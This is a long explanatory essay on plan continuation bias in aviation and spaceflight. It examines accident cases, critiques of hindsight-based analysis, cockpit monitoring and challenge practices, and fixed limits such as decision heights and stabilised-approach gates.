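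People in the US space industry also speak of "go fever", a rush to launch or finish a job that leads them to overlook problems. The term dates from the 1967 *Apollo 1* fire, which killed three astronauts during a ground test. Go fever is close to get-there-itis. A team can have it while its standards are intact, for instance if it skips a check that everyone agrees is necessary. Writers have applied the term to both shuttle accidents, where it describes the pressure to launch quite well. It does not explain why NASA approved flights with damaged rings in calmer moments, weeks before launch.

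### A test for telling them apart

One way to check whether an organisation's standard has drifted is to ask whether a rested newcomer from the same organisation would have made the same decision. The newcomer has the same training and habits and learns the same facts, but has put nothing into the plan. If the newcomer would also continue, the standard has probably drifted. If the newcomer would stop, the cause is more likely to be something about the moment, such as fatigue, workload or attachment to the plan. When Dismukes and his colleagues examined airline accidents, they instead imagined other crews under the same pressures.

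A newcomer who took over Flight 1455 at 1,000 feet would probably have gone around, because the aircraft was far outside limits that the captain could recite. That makes it mainly a case of momentary persistence. If the airline's pilots routinely ignored those limits, though, the newcomer might have continued too, and the case would fit normalization of deviance better. In the Flight Safety Foundation article, Berman and Dismukes cite considerable evidence that ordinary flights often depart from such limits, but the evidence is not specific to Southwest.

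A newcomer who read the *Challenger* reviews from late 1985 would have found the O-rings officially listed as an acceptable risk and would probably have approved the next flight, which indicates drift. The night before the launch is less clear, because the engineers who knew the rings best recommended stopping, and a newcomer might have listened to them. The participants were also trying to decide before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin, so some of the pressures behind plan continuation were present. Still, managers judged the engineers' warning against the record of accepted flights and in effect asked them to prove that the launch was unsafe.

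Flight 1420 better illustrates a mixture. A newcomer from American Airlines would probably have started the approach, because airline crews often flew through storms close to an airport, as they did at Dallas–Fort Worth. But a rested pilot who took over in the last minute, with the landing checklist unfinished and the runway disappearing in the rain, might well have gone around.

The answers are guesses, and knowing that an aircraft crashed makes it easier to imagine a newcomer stopping. An airline could test this by showing rested pilots the data from past approaches, including some that ended safely, and asking at each stage whether they would continue, without revealing the outcomes.

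### How each makes the other worse

If enough crews press on and land safely, pressing on becomes normal. The next crew then passes the old limit without noticing that they have a decision to make. By the time something does worry them, they have less time and attention left to deal with it.

Berman and Dismukes argue that pilots who repeatedly get away with deviations unconsciously lower their estimate of the risk and take greater chances. They inferred this from accident reviews and did not measure it in pilots. The claim is plausible because a run of safe outcomes feels like much stronger evidence of safety than it is.

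Before *Challenger*, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He also cited nearly 2,900 earlier solid-rocket flights, of which about 1 in 25 had failed.

| True risk per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
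| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% |

Someone who began by thinking that the engineers and the managers were equally likely to be right would still have given the engineers a 44 per cent chance after 24 safe flights. It takes about 300 safe flights in a row to be reasonably sure that the risk per flight is below 1 in 100, because at a risk of 1 in 100 a run that long would happen only 5 per cent of the time. NASA flew 87 missions between the two accidents, and at that same risk it had a 42 per cent chance of completing them all safely.

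Pilots have the same problem. If landing from a certain kind of bad approach causes an accident 1 time in 1,000, a pilot who does it 200 times has an 82 per cent chance of never having an accident. But if 1,000 pilots do the same, they will have about 200 accidents between them.

NASA could therefore learn very little about the risk from the shuttle's safe returns, but much more from the condition of the O-rings. Feynman pointed out that a system with a fairly high risk of failure will usually show troubles and near failures first. The April 1985 flight landed safely, but one of its primary rings had failed to seal and the backup had begun to burn.

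## Whether the bias is a mechanism or a hindsight label

The engineers who examined the burnt O-rings in 1985 did not know that *Challenger* would be lost, but everyone who has since studied their decisions does. Most studies of crews who pressed on were also done by people who already knew the outcome. Some researchers suspect that the "bias" comes largely from this knowledge. The best known are Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who work in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together.

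### The sceptics' argument

Dekker (2002) points out in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* that investigators start from the crash and work backwards, and keep finding places where the crew could have done something else. In hindsight, the flight looks like a series of choices that the pilots always got wrong, but they probably noticed few of these choices during the flight.

Knowing the ending also affects which evidence investigators pick. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, after its crew had accepted a late change of runway. The official investigators blamed haste. Their evidence included the captain's request to keep the speed up during the descent and, ten minutes later, a four-second exchange in which the first officer said they would "have to scramble to get down". Dekker objects that the investigators took such remarks from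 over half an hour of flying and ignored what happened in between. He argues that once they had settled on hurry as the theme, they found signs of it, and he calls the results "tautologies".

Any short account of Little Rock has this weakness to some degree, because it puts the wind shift, the wind-shear alert and the misheard gust next to each other and leaves out most of what the pilots were doing in the minutes between them.

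Dekker also doubts that crews usually made a "decision" to continue. He thinks they probably just carried on, because nothing they saw or expected gave them a reason to stop. This fits Little Rock well, but not Burbank, where the captain knew that his flaps would not extend at that speed and landed anyway.

*Human factors and folk models* (Dekker and Hollnagel, 2004) uses the example of complacency, a word investigators often apply to crews who failed to monitor their automation. Dekker and Hollnagel argue that such terms replace one label with another instead of breaking the behaviour into measurable parts, that no evidence could prove them wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for. Plan continuation bias is open to the same complaint. If the only evidence that a crew had the bias is that they continued, the bias cannot explain why they continued.

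Retelling makes the bias sound more like an established mechanism. Dismukes and colleagues wrote in 2006 that it "may prevent noticing subtle cues" that conditions have changed. *Why Smart Pilots Crash*, an Aviation Safety article about their research, drops the "may" and describes the bias as something that "works to actively prevent us from noticing".

Dekker accepts that the pattern exists. *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (2017) defines plan continuation as carrying on despite cues that, "in hindsight", warranted a change. He says it almost always happens because the early signs that the plan is safe are strong and clear, while the later signs of trouble are weak or contradictory. People also have to choose between revising their view at every small change, which leaves them behind events, and holding it steady, which risks holding it too long. On this account, pressing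 on with a failing plan results from a sensible habit, and it would be odd to call that habit a bias only when it fails.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) go further in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, arguing that safety researchers treat variation in how people work as a fault, when complex systems function only because people adjust to conditions that nobody planned for. The *Field Guide* describes a pilot who knew that arming the spoilers too soon after lowering the landing gear was risky, and worked out that four seconds was long enough to wait. He then moved his hand slowly from the gear lever straight to the spoiler handle every time, so that he would not forget to arm the spoilers. This broke the written procedure but guarded against the omission that occurred at Little Rock. The example shows that departing from a rule can be safe, but not how to tell a good adaptation from a bad one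 while it is happening, which a pilot needs to know.

### Judging when the ending is known

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight in 1975. He gave people a short account of an obscure conflict, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told some of them that one of the four had happened, and varied which one. People rated an outcome as more likely when they had been told it happened, and they rated the facts that pointed to it as more relevant. The effect remained when he asked them to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

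The change in relevance matters most for accident research. Someone who knows that a flight ended in a storm will see the wind reports as more important than they seemed at the time.

Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested whether the outcome of a case affects how many biases people see in it. They asked 37 doctors to read eight cases and pick out the cognitive biases in each from a list. The ending implied a correct diagnosis in half of the cases and a wrong one in the other half. The doctors found an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They reported individual biases between 73 and 125 per cent more often when it seemed wrong.

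Some increase is reasonable, since a wrong diagnosis is evidence that the thinking behind it was poor. The disagreement between the doctors is harder to excuse. Their agreement on whether a particular bias was present ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zwaan and colleagues had recruited them from a society devoted to improving diagnosis, though the cases were deliberately ambiguous. Such low agreement casts doubt on any count of premature closure that relies on experts reading the files of cases that went wrong.

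Accident investigators have cockpit recordings, months of time and colleagues to argue with, so they may avoid hindsight bias better than doctors filling in a web survey. Researchers could test this by giving several teams of investigators the same cockpit transcript with different endings.

### The approaches nobody investigates

Suppose that on 100,000 approaches the aircraft is outside the limits at 1,000 feet. The crews continue 95,000 times and go around 5,000 times, and one go-around in 10,000 ends in an accident. The table shows what the accident files would contain at three levels of risk from continuing.

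| Risk of continuing | Expected accidents after continuing | Expected accidents after going around | Share of accidents in which the crew continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 (half the risk of going around) | 4.75 | 0.5 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 (the same risk) | 9.5 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 3 in 10,000 (three times the risk) | 28.5 | 0.5 | 98% |

Most crews press on, so accident files would be full of crews who did so even if pressing on were the safer choice. Measuring how dangerous it is also requires knowing how many crews continued and landed safely.

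A single accident is also weak evidence of why the crew continued. Suppose a fifth of the crews who continue do so because of a bias, while the rest have judged the situation sensibly. If both groups run the same risk, the chance that a crew in an accident was biased is still 20 per cent. If the biased crews run four times the risk, the chance rises to 50 per cent, and an investigator who wrote "bias" in every report would be wrong half the time.

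But those safe landings do not show that the crews were right to continue, since a bad gamble can succeed nearly every time, as in the earlier cargo example.

Airlines can fill in part of the missing count from data recorded on ordinary flights. Dismukes and colleagues cite a NASA analysis of 16,000 flights. In more than 1 per cent of them, or over 160 flights, the aircraft arrived too high or too fast, which led to unstabilised approaches and then to landings outside normal limits. Accident investigators presumably never looked at most of these cases.

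### How far the replies go

The NASA team already accepted much of the sceptics' case. They note in their slides that no formula tells a crew when to give up an approach near a thunderstorm, and that company guidance is usually generic. The crew has to judge from fragments of information. If the judgment is wrong, investigators attribute the accident to crew error, although another flight may have landed without difficulty a minute or two before.

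Dismukes and colleagues asked why any crew might have made the same mistake, knowing only what the pilots knew. This reduces the problem of cues that look obvious afterwards but can't remove it, since the team knew how every flight had ended and Fischhoff's participants could not disregard an outcome they knew. The method also doesn't correct for selection, because all 19 flights were accidents. The question nearly always has a plausible answer, so finding one is weak evidence that it is right. Dismukes and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on how typical the accident crews' actions were.

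Batt and O'Hare dealt with selection more directly, sorting their Australian reports by what the pilot did, whatever the outcome. They justify this with two flights. A study of accidents would have included only the second, though its pilot made the better decision. In the first, a pilot bound for Moorabbin with three passengers flew into cloud, and a controller guided him out by radar to land safely. In the second, a pilot flying to Albury with his family saw that a cold front was moving faster than forecast and decided to return. When the weather got worse, he chose a field and flew over it to check for obstacles before landing, but long grass hid a drainage ditch, which wrecked the aircraft and broke his arm.

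Batt and O'Hare's groups still depend partly on luck. The Moorabbin pilot had begun turning back when the weather closed in behind him, yet they describe the flight as VFR into IMC. So the category includes some pilots who changed their plan, but too late. The cases also come from a database of reported accidents and incidents, which would not include a pilot who turned back early and had nothing to report.

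Simulator studies avoid both problems. The researchers choose the weather that every pilot meets and decide beforehand what counts as continuing. Most of the Illinois pilots flew on below the legal minimum and nobody crashed, so hindsight about a crash cannot have created the pattern. This result is the best evidence against the claim that plan continuation exists only in accident reports.

The Illinois study is weaker evidence against the claim that the word "bias" explains nothing. The pilots who continued had overestimated the visibility, so Dekker would say that flying on made sense to them.

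Mickaël Causse and colleagues came closer to testing a cause. In their simplified landing task, people decided whether to land or go around using an instrument display that was sometimes ambiguous. When the payments made going around costly, people made riskier decisions to land. Because the researchers controlled the payments, the result doesn't depend on inferring a motive afterwards. But a person rationally weighing the payoffs might do the same in a game where nobody can die. The experiment shows that the cost of stopping affects the choice, which fits airlines' fears about fuel and schedules, though it doesn't show attachment to the original plan.

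### One mechanism or several

A researcher who wanted to isolate attachment to a plan would have to give two groups the same evidence and payoffs, and vary only whether they had already started on the plan. The medical experiments come close. The Swiss students all saw the same simulated heart attack, but far fewer recognised it if they had first heard that it was a blood clot in the lungs. An early idea can therefore change how people read later evidence, and this finding doesn't rely on judging a crash in hindsight. Staw's experiment also varied one factor, responsibility for the first choice, but others have had trouble repeating its results.

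At least four separate causes have some experimental support: misjudging a gradual change, interpreting new evidence in light of an old belief, what would be lost by stopping, and pressure from other people. Overload is probably another cause, though the evidence for it comes mostly from accidents. These causes can occur separately. The Burbank captain had the contrary evidence in front of him, while the Swiss students had no destination to reach and no passengers to disappoint. The causes also need different remedies, since better weather displays will not help a pilot who already knows the weather is bad.

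"Plan continuation" is therefore best understood as the name of a pattern with several causes, like "fever" in medicine. The pattern is real, and researchers can count it in a simulator, but the evidence does not support the claim that a single bias causes it everywhere.

Specific claims about the bias can be tested, which partly answers Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint about labels that nothing could disprove. For example, the NASA slides say that the bias appears to get stronger as people near the end of a task, but simulator tests of this have had conflicting results.

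### How investigators use the term now

On 26 January 2020 a helicopter entered cloud near Calabasas, California, and hit a hillside, killing the pilot and all eight passengers, including the basketball player Kobe Bryant. The NTSB concluded in 2021 that the pilot had continued visual flight into IMC, become disoriented and lost control. It listed his plan continuation bias as a contributing factor, along with probable self-imposed pressure and the operator's poor safety oversight. It also found that the bias had grown stronger as he neared the destination.

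The helicopter had no flight recorders and the pilot was dead, so the Board had to infer his state of mind from his radio calls, his flight path and the accounts of people who knew him. Some of its other findings were more specific. It thought he had no alternative plan, and it found no evidence that the company or the client had pushed him to complete the flight. An operator can address the lack of an alternative plan by requiring pilots to name a place to divert to before they leave. It is hard to see what an operator could do with the finding of bias that it could not do with the others.

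Investigators do not use the term "plan continuation bias" consistently. Aerossurance's *Complacency* lists a police helicopter accident in which the pilot passed up chances to land as conditions worsened on a demanding night flight. That sounds like plan continuation, but the NTSB identified complacency.

*Plan Continuation Error and the Five Hazardous Attitudes* (Rosser, 2025) looks for the causes of the bias in five attitudes that the FAA teaches pilots to watch for in themselves: macho, impulsivity, resignation, invulnerability and anti-authority. Rosser matches each attitude to an event. He attributes Little Rock to invulnerability, because the crew "believed that an accident would not happen", and Burbank to anti-authority, because the crew broke the company's rules.

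The attitudes have the same problem. The evidence that the Burbank crew had an anti-authority attitude is that they broke the rules, which is what the attitude is supposed to explain. Rosser also says that the Little Rock pilots knowingly landed in too strong a crosswind, although the first officer had misheard the last wind report as one well within the limit. In his example of resignation, a first officer flying an approach in icing conditions with a flap fault asked, "Should I go around?" The captain told her to keep descending, and she did. Someone else could read this exchange as a captain overruling a colleague who was right.

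Rosser cites a 2006 study by Wetmore and Lu as evidence that the attitudes matter. They found signs of more than one hazardous attitude in 37 of 50 fatal accident reports, and those pilots had made five times as many poor decisions. But Wetmore and Lu identified the attitudes from the reports, knowing that every flight had been fatal. The doctors in Zwaan's study found twice as many faults in a case when they believed it had gone wrong, so readers of fatal accident reports could easily find too many faults as well.

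Researchers could test the idea better by giving pilots the FAA's questionnaire on the five attitudes before a simulated flight into worsening weather, then checking whether the high scorers flew further than the others. Rosser recommends that every student fill in the questionnaire.

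## Crew monitoring and the duty to challenge

The FAA's questionnaire relies on pilots noticing a weakness in themselves, but on an airliner a second pilot can also notice it. The pilot flying handles the controls or the autopilot. The pilot monitoring works the radio, reads the checklists, watches the instruments and should speak up about anything that looks wrong, including the other pilot's decisions. Pilots usually swap these roles from one flight to the next, but the captain is in command in either role.

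Crew monitoring is in principle a good defence against plan continuation, because the monitoring pilot can spare more attention to ask whether the approach still makes sense. In the Little Rock and Burbank accidents, the first officer was monitoring, but neither captain heard a call to go around.

### How often monitoring failed

The 1994 NTSB study that is the source of the 75 per cent figure is also the best-known evidence on monitoring. In 31 of the 37 accidents it reviewed (84 per cent), someone failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's error. The Board counted 70 such failures, 65 of which involved an error it had named as a cause of the accident or a contributing factor.

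Crews were worst at challenging tactical decision errors, leaving 28 of 51 (55 per cent) unchallenged, compared with 42 of the 181 other errors (23 per cent). Twenty of the 28 were omissions, such as not going around. The Board suggests that omissions are hard to challenge because nothing happens to draw attention to them. A captain who should go around may have a minute to do it, so the first officer has no obvious moment to speak and can keep hoping that the captain is about to act. Questioning the captain's judgment is also harder than pointing out a forgotten switch.

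The captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents, although captains fly only about half of all flights. Captains often take the controls in bad weather, so the Board set aside 22 accidents in which circumstances like this might have made the captain more likely to be flying. The captain was flying in 13 of the other 15. If captains and first officers flew equally often, the captain would be flying in at least 13 of 15 accidents by chance about once in 270 times. The Board still declined to draw a conclusion from this result.

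Where records existed, 11 of 15 accidents happened on the pilots' first day together. Schedules from two airlines suggested that only 7 to 30 per cent of crews would be on their first day together.

The Board could not tell whether the monitoring pilots had missed the errors or had seen them and kept quiet, and these two problems would need different remedies. The 84 per cent figure also does not measure how often monitoring fails in general, because all 37 flights had ended in accidents.

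### Why the monitor stays silent

An authority gradient probably helped keep Fischer's guide quiet on Everest. Cockpits have authority gradients too, and a steep one may make the first officer reluctant to speak up. James Albright, a former US Air Force pilot who writes about flight safety, adds that the gradient can be inverted, so that the first officer is really running the flight.

Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues (1998), in *Status and Cockpit Dynamics*, argue that first officers' reluctance to challenge captains comes from an ordinary social process, in which people who recognise a difference in status carry it into whatever they do together. People often blame domineering captains or timid first officers instead, but if this argument is right, hiring bolder first officers would help only a little.

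In a small French experiment, student pilots became more willing to land in risky conditions when paired with a captain. Fabre and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchy in the Cockpit*, asked 17 student pilots to judge 50 landing scenarios, first alone and then with a uniformed Airbus A380 captain. The captain told them an invented story about landing in difficult conditions, and chose to land in all but the most dangerous scenarios. According to an article in The Conversation, the students became 19 per cent more likely to land in moderately risky scenarios and 15 per cent more likely in highly risky ones. In the moderately risky scenarios they became bolder before they knew the captain's choice, perhaps to impress him, but in the highly risky ones they changed only after hearing it. The researchers had made the difference in authority as large as they could, so the effect on an experienced first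 officer is probably smaller.

Status can't fully explain why crew members stay silent about errors. A Flight Safety Foundation article on a review of this research mentions a 2010 study in which captains and first officers were equally unlikely to challenge errors.

Sometimes both pilots are looking at the same wrong information. On 14 November 1990, Alitalia Flight 404 was approaching Zurich in the dark with a faulty radio receiver that showed the aircraft exactly on the correct descent path. The first officer, who was flying, noticed that the two pilots' readings disagreed. They switched both sets of displays to the captain's receiver, which was the faulty one. This also turned off the warning that compares the two pilots' readings. About 300 feet above runway level, the first officer realised how low they were, called a go-around and started to climb. The captain, who had apparently misread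 his altimeter by 1,000 feet, told him not to go around. The aircraft hit a hill 19 seconds after the first officer began the go-around, killing all 46 people aboard. Investigators calculated that the go-around would have succeeded.

If each of two pilots independently notices 60 per cent of failing approaches, at least one of them will notice 84 per cent. If both rely on the same instrument, the figure could stay at 60 per cent.

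The monitoring pilot's workload also snowballs when an approach is failing. At Little Rock, the monitoring pilot misheard the wind. Stress probably adds to such errors, but how much is hard to say. In their NASA review, *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan (2015) identified 212 errors in 12 airline accidents but could not separate the effects of stress from those of workload and time pressure.

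### Hints and commands

A first officer who does speak up may do so too gently. Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, gave 157 male pilots from three US airlines short descriptions of a colleague's mistake and asked them to write exactly what they would say. In one description, the colleague was flying towards a storm 25 miles ahead. The researchers sorted the requests into six types, shown here from most to least forceful.

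| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." |
| Crew obligation | "I think we need to deviate right about now." |
| Crew suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." |
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." |

Captains favoured commands, which made up 47 per cent of their requests when the risk was low and 63 per cent when it was high. First officers favoured hints, even at high risk, when their use of crew obligation statements rose from 4 to 16 per cent. The pattern was similar but weaker among 376 pilots from three European countries, and in one of those countries first officers switched mainly to commands when the risk was high. Among 31 American women pilots, requests again varied with rank, not gender.

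Fischer and Orasanu then asked 63 pilots how well each kind of request would work on them. Both ranks rated "we need to" statements above commands, even when the risk was high. Giving a reason raised the rating further without making the request seem less direct. So the pilots seemed to know a more effective way to make requests than the one they used.

The ratings may favour politeness, though, because Fischer and Orasanu defined an effective request partly as one that kept a good atmosphere in the crew. Captains even rated hints from first officers above commands from them. The pilots also wrote their responses at a desk, with no alarm sounding and nobody beside them to offend, so first officers in flight could be blunter or quieter.

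### Speaking up and being ignored

Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, studied cockpit voice transcripts from 172 accidents and found that the crew had raised a safety concern in all but two. The apparent contradiction with the NTSB arises because the Board asked whether anyone had challenged a particular error, while a crew could satisfy Noort's test by raising a concern about something else. Noort and colleagues conclude that listening needs at least as much attention as speaking up. Their sample contains only accidents, so it cannot show how often speaking up prevents one.

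On 22 May 2010, an Air India Express captain woke up near the end of a night flight to Mangalore and began his descent too late. The first officer asked, "Go around?", then repeated the call and said the approach was unstabilised, and finally transmitted "Go around, Captain" over the radio. The captain landed with about 2,800 feet of runway left. The aircraft went over the edge of the hilltop airport, killing 158 of the 166 people aboard. Albright points out that the airline made crews file a report after every go-around, which some pilots said added to the pressure on them.

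On 24 September 2025, a United Express jet was landing at Roanoke, Virginia, in heavy rain, and the first officer had calculated a margin of only about 200 feet. The captain had already explained where they would go if they abandoned the landing. According to the preliminary report, the first officer called for a go-around after the jet crossed the start of the runway and again about halfway along it, but the captain continued. The calls were clear but came very late. The jet ran off the end of the runway into a bed of crushable material that stopped it, and nobody died.

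*Safety listening* (Pandolfo, 2025) analysed 412 incidents. It reports that when crews engaged with a concern, they regained an accurate picture of the situation and the incident was less severe. The causation may partly run the other way, since a crew with a minor problem has more time to listen.

### Who should be flying

If captains are better placed to challenge, it may be safer for them to monitor. Becker and Ayton (2024), in *Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment on Aviation Accidents and Incidents*, could identify the pilot flying in 841 accidents and incidents worldwide from 2000 to 2020. The captain was flying in 71 per cent of them, and in 80 per cent of those that destroyed the aircraft. Captains taking over at the last moment do not fully explain the imbalance. Even with those takeovers counted as the first officer flying, the captain was the pilot flying in most of the events.

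Bird strikes, which don't depend on who is at the controls, were used to check that captains and first officers normally fly equally often. The captain was flying in 14 of 30 strikes. That makes it very unlikely that captains normally do 71 per cent of the flying, but they could do 60 per cent. The check also can't rule out that captains choose to fly in the worst weather, when accidents are more likely.

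*How role assignment impacts decision-making in high-risk environments* (Behrend and Dehais, 2020) avoids this problem by assigning the roles in a simulator experiment. It put 62 airline pilots on an approach with a colleague instructed to stay neutral. The cockpit display showed a 17-knot tailwind, above the aircraft's 10-knot limit, while the controller kept reporting a wind within the limit. Of the pilots, 47 per cent chose to go around. Monitoring captains called for a go-around more often than monitoring first officers, but the difference between ranks among the pilots flying could have been chance.

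Eye-tracking suggests that the first officers stayed silent even though they had looked at the wind display. Monitoring pilots of both ranks looked at it far more than the pilots flying did. The airline's procedures allowed the crews to land, so the first officers may reasonably have trusted the controller. Most pilots said they had put off the decision as long as possible to see whether the wind would drop.

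Some airlines use a "monitored approach", in which the first officer flies down to the decision height while the captain watches. But when things get difficult, captains tend to take over the flying and leave the first officer to monitor. In 52 of the 55 announced changes of control that Becker and Ayton found, the captain took over from the first officer.

### From callout to taking control

Airlines try to make a challenge depend less on courage by laying down what the monitor says and when. The details vary, but the usual steps are:

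1. **Standard callout.** The monitor reports a deviation in set words, such as "speed" or "sink rate". Because everyone does this on every flight, it doesn't sound like a criticism.
2. **Concern and proposal.** If the pilot flying does not correct the problem, the monitor says what is wrong and what the crew should do, as in "We're 40 knots fast, we need to go around."
3. **Command.** The monitor says "Go around", and does not phrase it as a question.
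4. **Taking control.** The monitor says "I have control" and flies the go-around.

Trainers call this graded assertiveness. The two-challenge rule sets a limit on it. If the pilot flying does not respond properly to two challenges, the monitor assumes that pilot is incapacitated and takes control. The monitor does not have to decide whether the captain has had a stroke or is fixated on the runway, because the rule covers both.

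A fast descent leaves little time for these steps. A normal descent from 1,000 feet to the ground takes about 85 seconds, but at Flight 1455's rate of 2,624 feet a minute it takes about 23. A monitor who starts at 1,000 feet and waits five seconds for an answer after each of the first three steps would take control after 15 seconds, at about 350 feet. If the monitor hesitated for eight seconds before the first step, the aircraft would reach the ground at about the moment the monitor took control. Without that delay, a monitor following the two-challenge rule would take control after 10 seconds, at about 560 feet.

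Taking control is also the step that first officers find hardest. In 2021 the first officer of a business jet landing at Reading, Pennsylvania, called for a go-around four times before the jet ran off the runway. He told investigators he had felt like "just a passenger" and could have done nothing more except wrestle for the controls. Such a struggle is a real danger. In 22 of Becker and Ayton's 841 events, the pilots were making opposing control inputs.

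Many airlines therefore let either pilot order a go-around and require the pilot flying to obey, as the airline in Behrend and Dehais's experiment did, so landing requires both pilots to agree. The rule has a drawback, since about one go-around in ten has a hazardous outcome, according to The Conversation. The rule would have saved Flight 404 if the captain had followed it. But crews don't always follow their airline's go-around rules, and this one works only if a pilot speaks up.

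### Whether training helps

Airlines began crew resource management training in the early 1980s, after NASA researchers found that poor communication and leadership had contributed to several jet accidents. The training teaches captains to invite challenges and first officers to make them, and international rules have required it since 1995. The NTSB also wanted crews to practice this in the simulator, with the pilot flying sometimes making a deliberate mistake for the other pilot to catch. The board asked for role-playing exercises in assertiveness after a 2009 crash in which, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, the first officer did not press the captain about continuing the approach with a flap problem.

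Training improves attitudes, at least for a while, but the NTSB cites NASA and FAA research showing that the improvement tends to disappear without regular refreshers. The evidence that training changes behaviour in an emergency is weaker. Noort and colleagues found that speaking up and listening changed over the decades only in airlines from countries where people are less accepting of differences in power. The effects there were small, and a national average is a poor guide to how two particular pilots will behave.

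Nobody has shown how much the training reduces accidents. In 1997 the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, judged that pilots had not used the training's principles correctly in about 15 of the 169 major-airline accidents it reviewed, but that count does not measure how many accidents the training prevented. Accident rates have fallen since the 1980s, but aircraft and warning systems have also improved. Serious accidents are so rare that comparing airlines with different training would take many years.

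Becker and Ayton consider their results evidence that the training has failed, because the share of events with the captain flying rose between 2000 and 2020, but the share alone doesn't show this. If yearly accidents fell from 100 to 50, and those with the captain flying fell from 65 to 37, the captain's share would rise from 65 to 74 per cent even though accidents had become much rarer with either pilot flying. Training could produce this result if captains improved as monitors faster than first officers improved as challengers.

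## Limits fixed in advance: decision heights, weather minimums and stopping rules

A colleague's challenge works only if the colleague notices the problem and speaks up in time. A limit fixed in advance leaves the crew less to work out, because somebody has already decided when to stop, usually at a desk and with nothing to lose by stopping. Airline pilots fly with several such limits, but they ignore one of the most important about 97 per cent of the time.

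### Decision heights

On an instrument approach, pilots descend towards a runway they may not be able to see. If they can't see enough to land when they reach the decision height, they must go around. The aviation authority's designers set this height for each approach, based on nearby obstacles and the accuracy of the guidance. With a standard instrument landing system it is usually 200 feet above the runway, about 17 seconds from touchdown at a normal rate of descent.

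The published height is only a minimum. Angle of Attack's *Takeoff and Landing Under Ifr*, which reproduces the US rule, lists separate minimums for the approach, the captain and the aircraft's equipment, and the highest one applies. Another US rule on the Angle of Attack site, for shared-ownership fleets, raises the minimum height by 100 feet and the minimum visibility by half a mile if the captain has commanded that type of turbine aircraft for less than 100 hours. A captain who is new to the type therefore gets higher limits without having to admit doubt.

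Rotate Pilot's *14 CFR 91.175* gives three conditions for descending below the decision height. The aircraft must be in a position to land, the visibility must meet the minimum, and the pilot must distinctly see at least one item from a list that includes the approach lights, the runway threshold and its markings. The first two conditions take some judgment, but the third depends on what the pilot can see at that moment, and none requires predicting whether the weather will improve. Pilots are still tempted to make that prediction, and AOPA's *Three Key Things* describes their reluctance to go around when the weather seems to be clearing as they reach the limit.

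A pilot who cannot see enough must fly a missed approach, the published climb for that runway. Under FAA guidance, pilots who abandon the approach early should still follow its track as far as the missed approach point, which keeps them on a route that designers have checked for obstacles. Crews talk through this climb before they descend and practise it in simulators, so they don't have to work out an escape in the last 17 seconds.

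The test covers only what the pilot can see. At Little Rock it could not have revealed the crosswind or the unfinished checklist.

### Weather minimums

Some limits apply before the approach begins. With some exceptions, eCFR's *Takeoff and landing weather minimums*, a US regulation for certain large aircraft, bars pilots from starting an instrument approach if the latest reported visibility is below the operator's landing minimum, even if a controller has cleared them. Crews face this limit while the runway is still miles away and diverting is easy. They also get the visibility from a weather report, so they don't have to estimate it as the pilots in the Illinois simulator did.

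### Stabilised-approach gates

A gate is a height at which the crew checks that the approach is stabilised. Airlines typically require the approach to be stabilised by 1,000 feet in cloud and by 500 feet in clear weather, and if it isn't, the crew must go around. IATA, the airlines' trade association, expects each operator to define its own criteria and insist on strict compliance (*Unstable Approaches*, 2015). *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft*, by Campbell, Zaal and colleagues, lists as many as eight things to check, including speed, descent rate, engine power, bank angle and distance from the ideal path.

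| | Decision height | Stabilised-approach gate |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | Aviation authority | Airline |
| What the crew checks | Mainly whether they can see the runway or its lights | Up to eight readings, some of them changing constantly |
| What they see if they fail the check | Usually cloud | Usually the runway |
| What they break by continuing | The law | Company procedure |

No study cited here directly compares how often crews obey the two. Blajev and Curtis (2017) provide some indirect evidence in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Flight Safety Foundation. They asked pilots who had both gone around and landed from an unstable approach to describe one or the other, chosen at random. The pilots reported poor visual reference in 19 per cent of the go-arounds and 10 per cent of the landings. This is consistent with crews stopping more readily when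 they can't see, but cloud is frightening in itself, so the rule may not be the reason.

Crews also violate decision heights, as at Presque Isle. Blajev and Curtis reviewed 64 go-arounds, including nine fatal accidents, and found that descending below the minimum before going around was a particular precursor of the fatal accidents.

### What makes a limit bind

The comparison, together with cases such as Hall's turnaround time on Everest, suggests that a limit is more likely to hold if:

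- Someone with no stake in the result sets it beforehand.
- The operator reaches it at a definite point, such as a height that an automatic voice calls out.
- The test is simple and concerns the present, so the operator doesn't have to guess whether things will improve.
- Stopping is the default, and continuing needs a positive reason.
- The operator has practised the way out and still has enough height, fuel or time to use it.
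- Somebody will notice if the operator carries on, and will do something about it.
- The people who have to obey the limit think it is reasonable.

Nobody has tested these features one at a time, so it is hard to say which matter most. Lack of a way out can't explain why crews ignore gates, because a crew at 500 feet can fly the same published climb as a crew at 200 feet and has more room to begin it.

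### The 3 per cent

In Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), a vice president of the foundation said that about 4 per cent of approaches are unstable and that crews go around from only about 3 per cent of those. At those rates, crews would continue about 38,800 of the 40,000 or so unstable approaches in every million.

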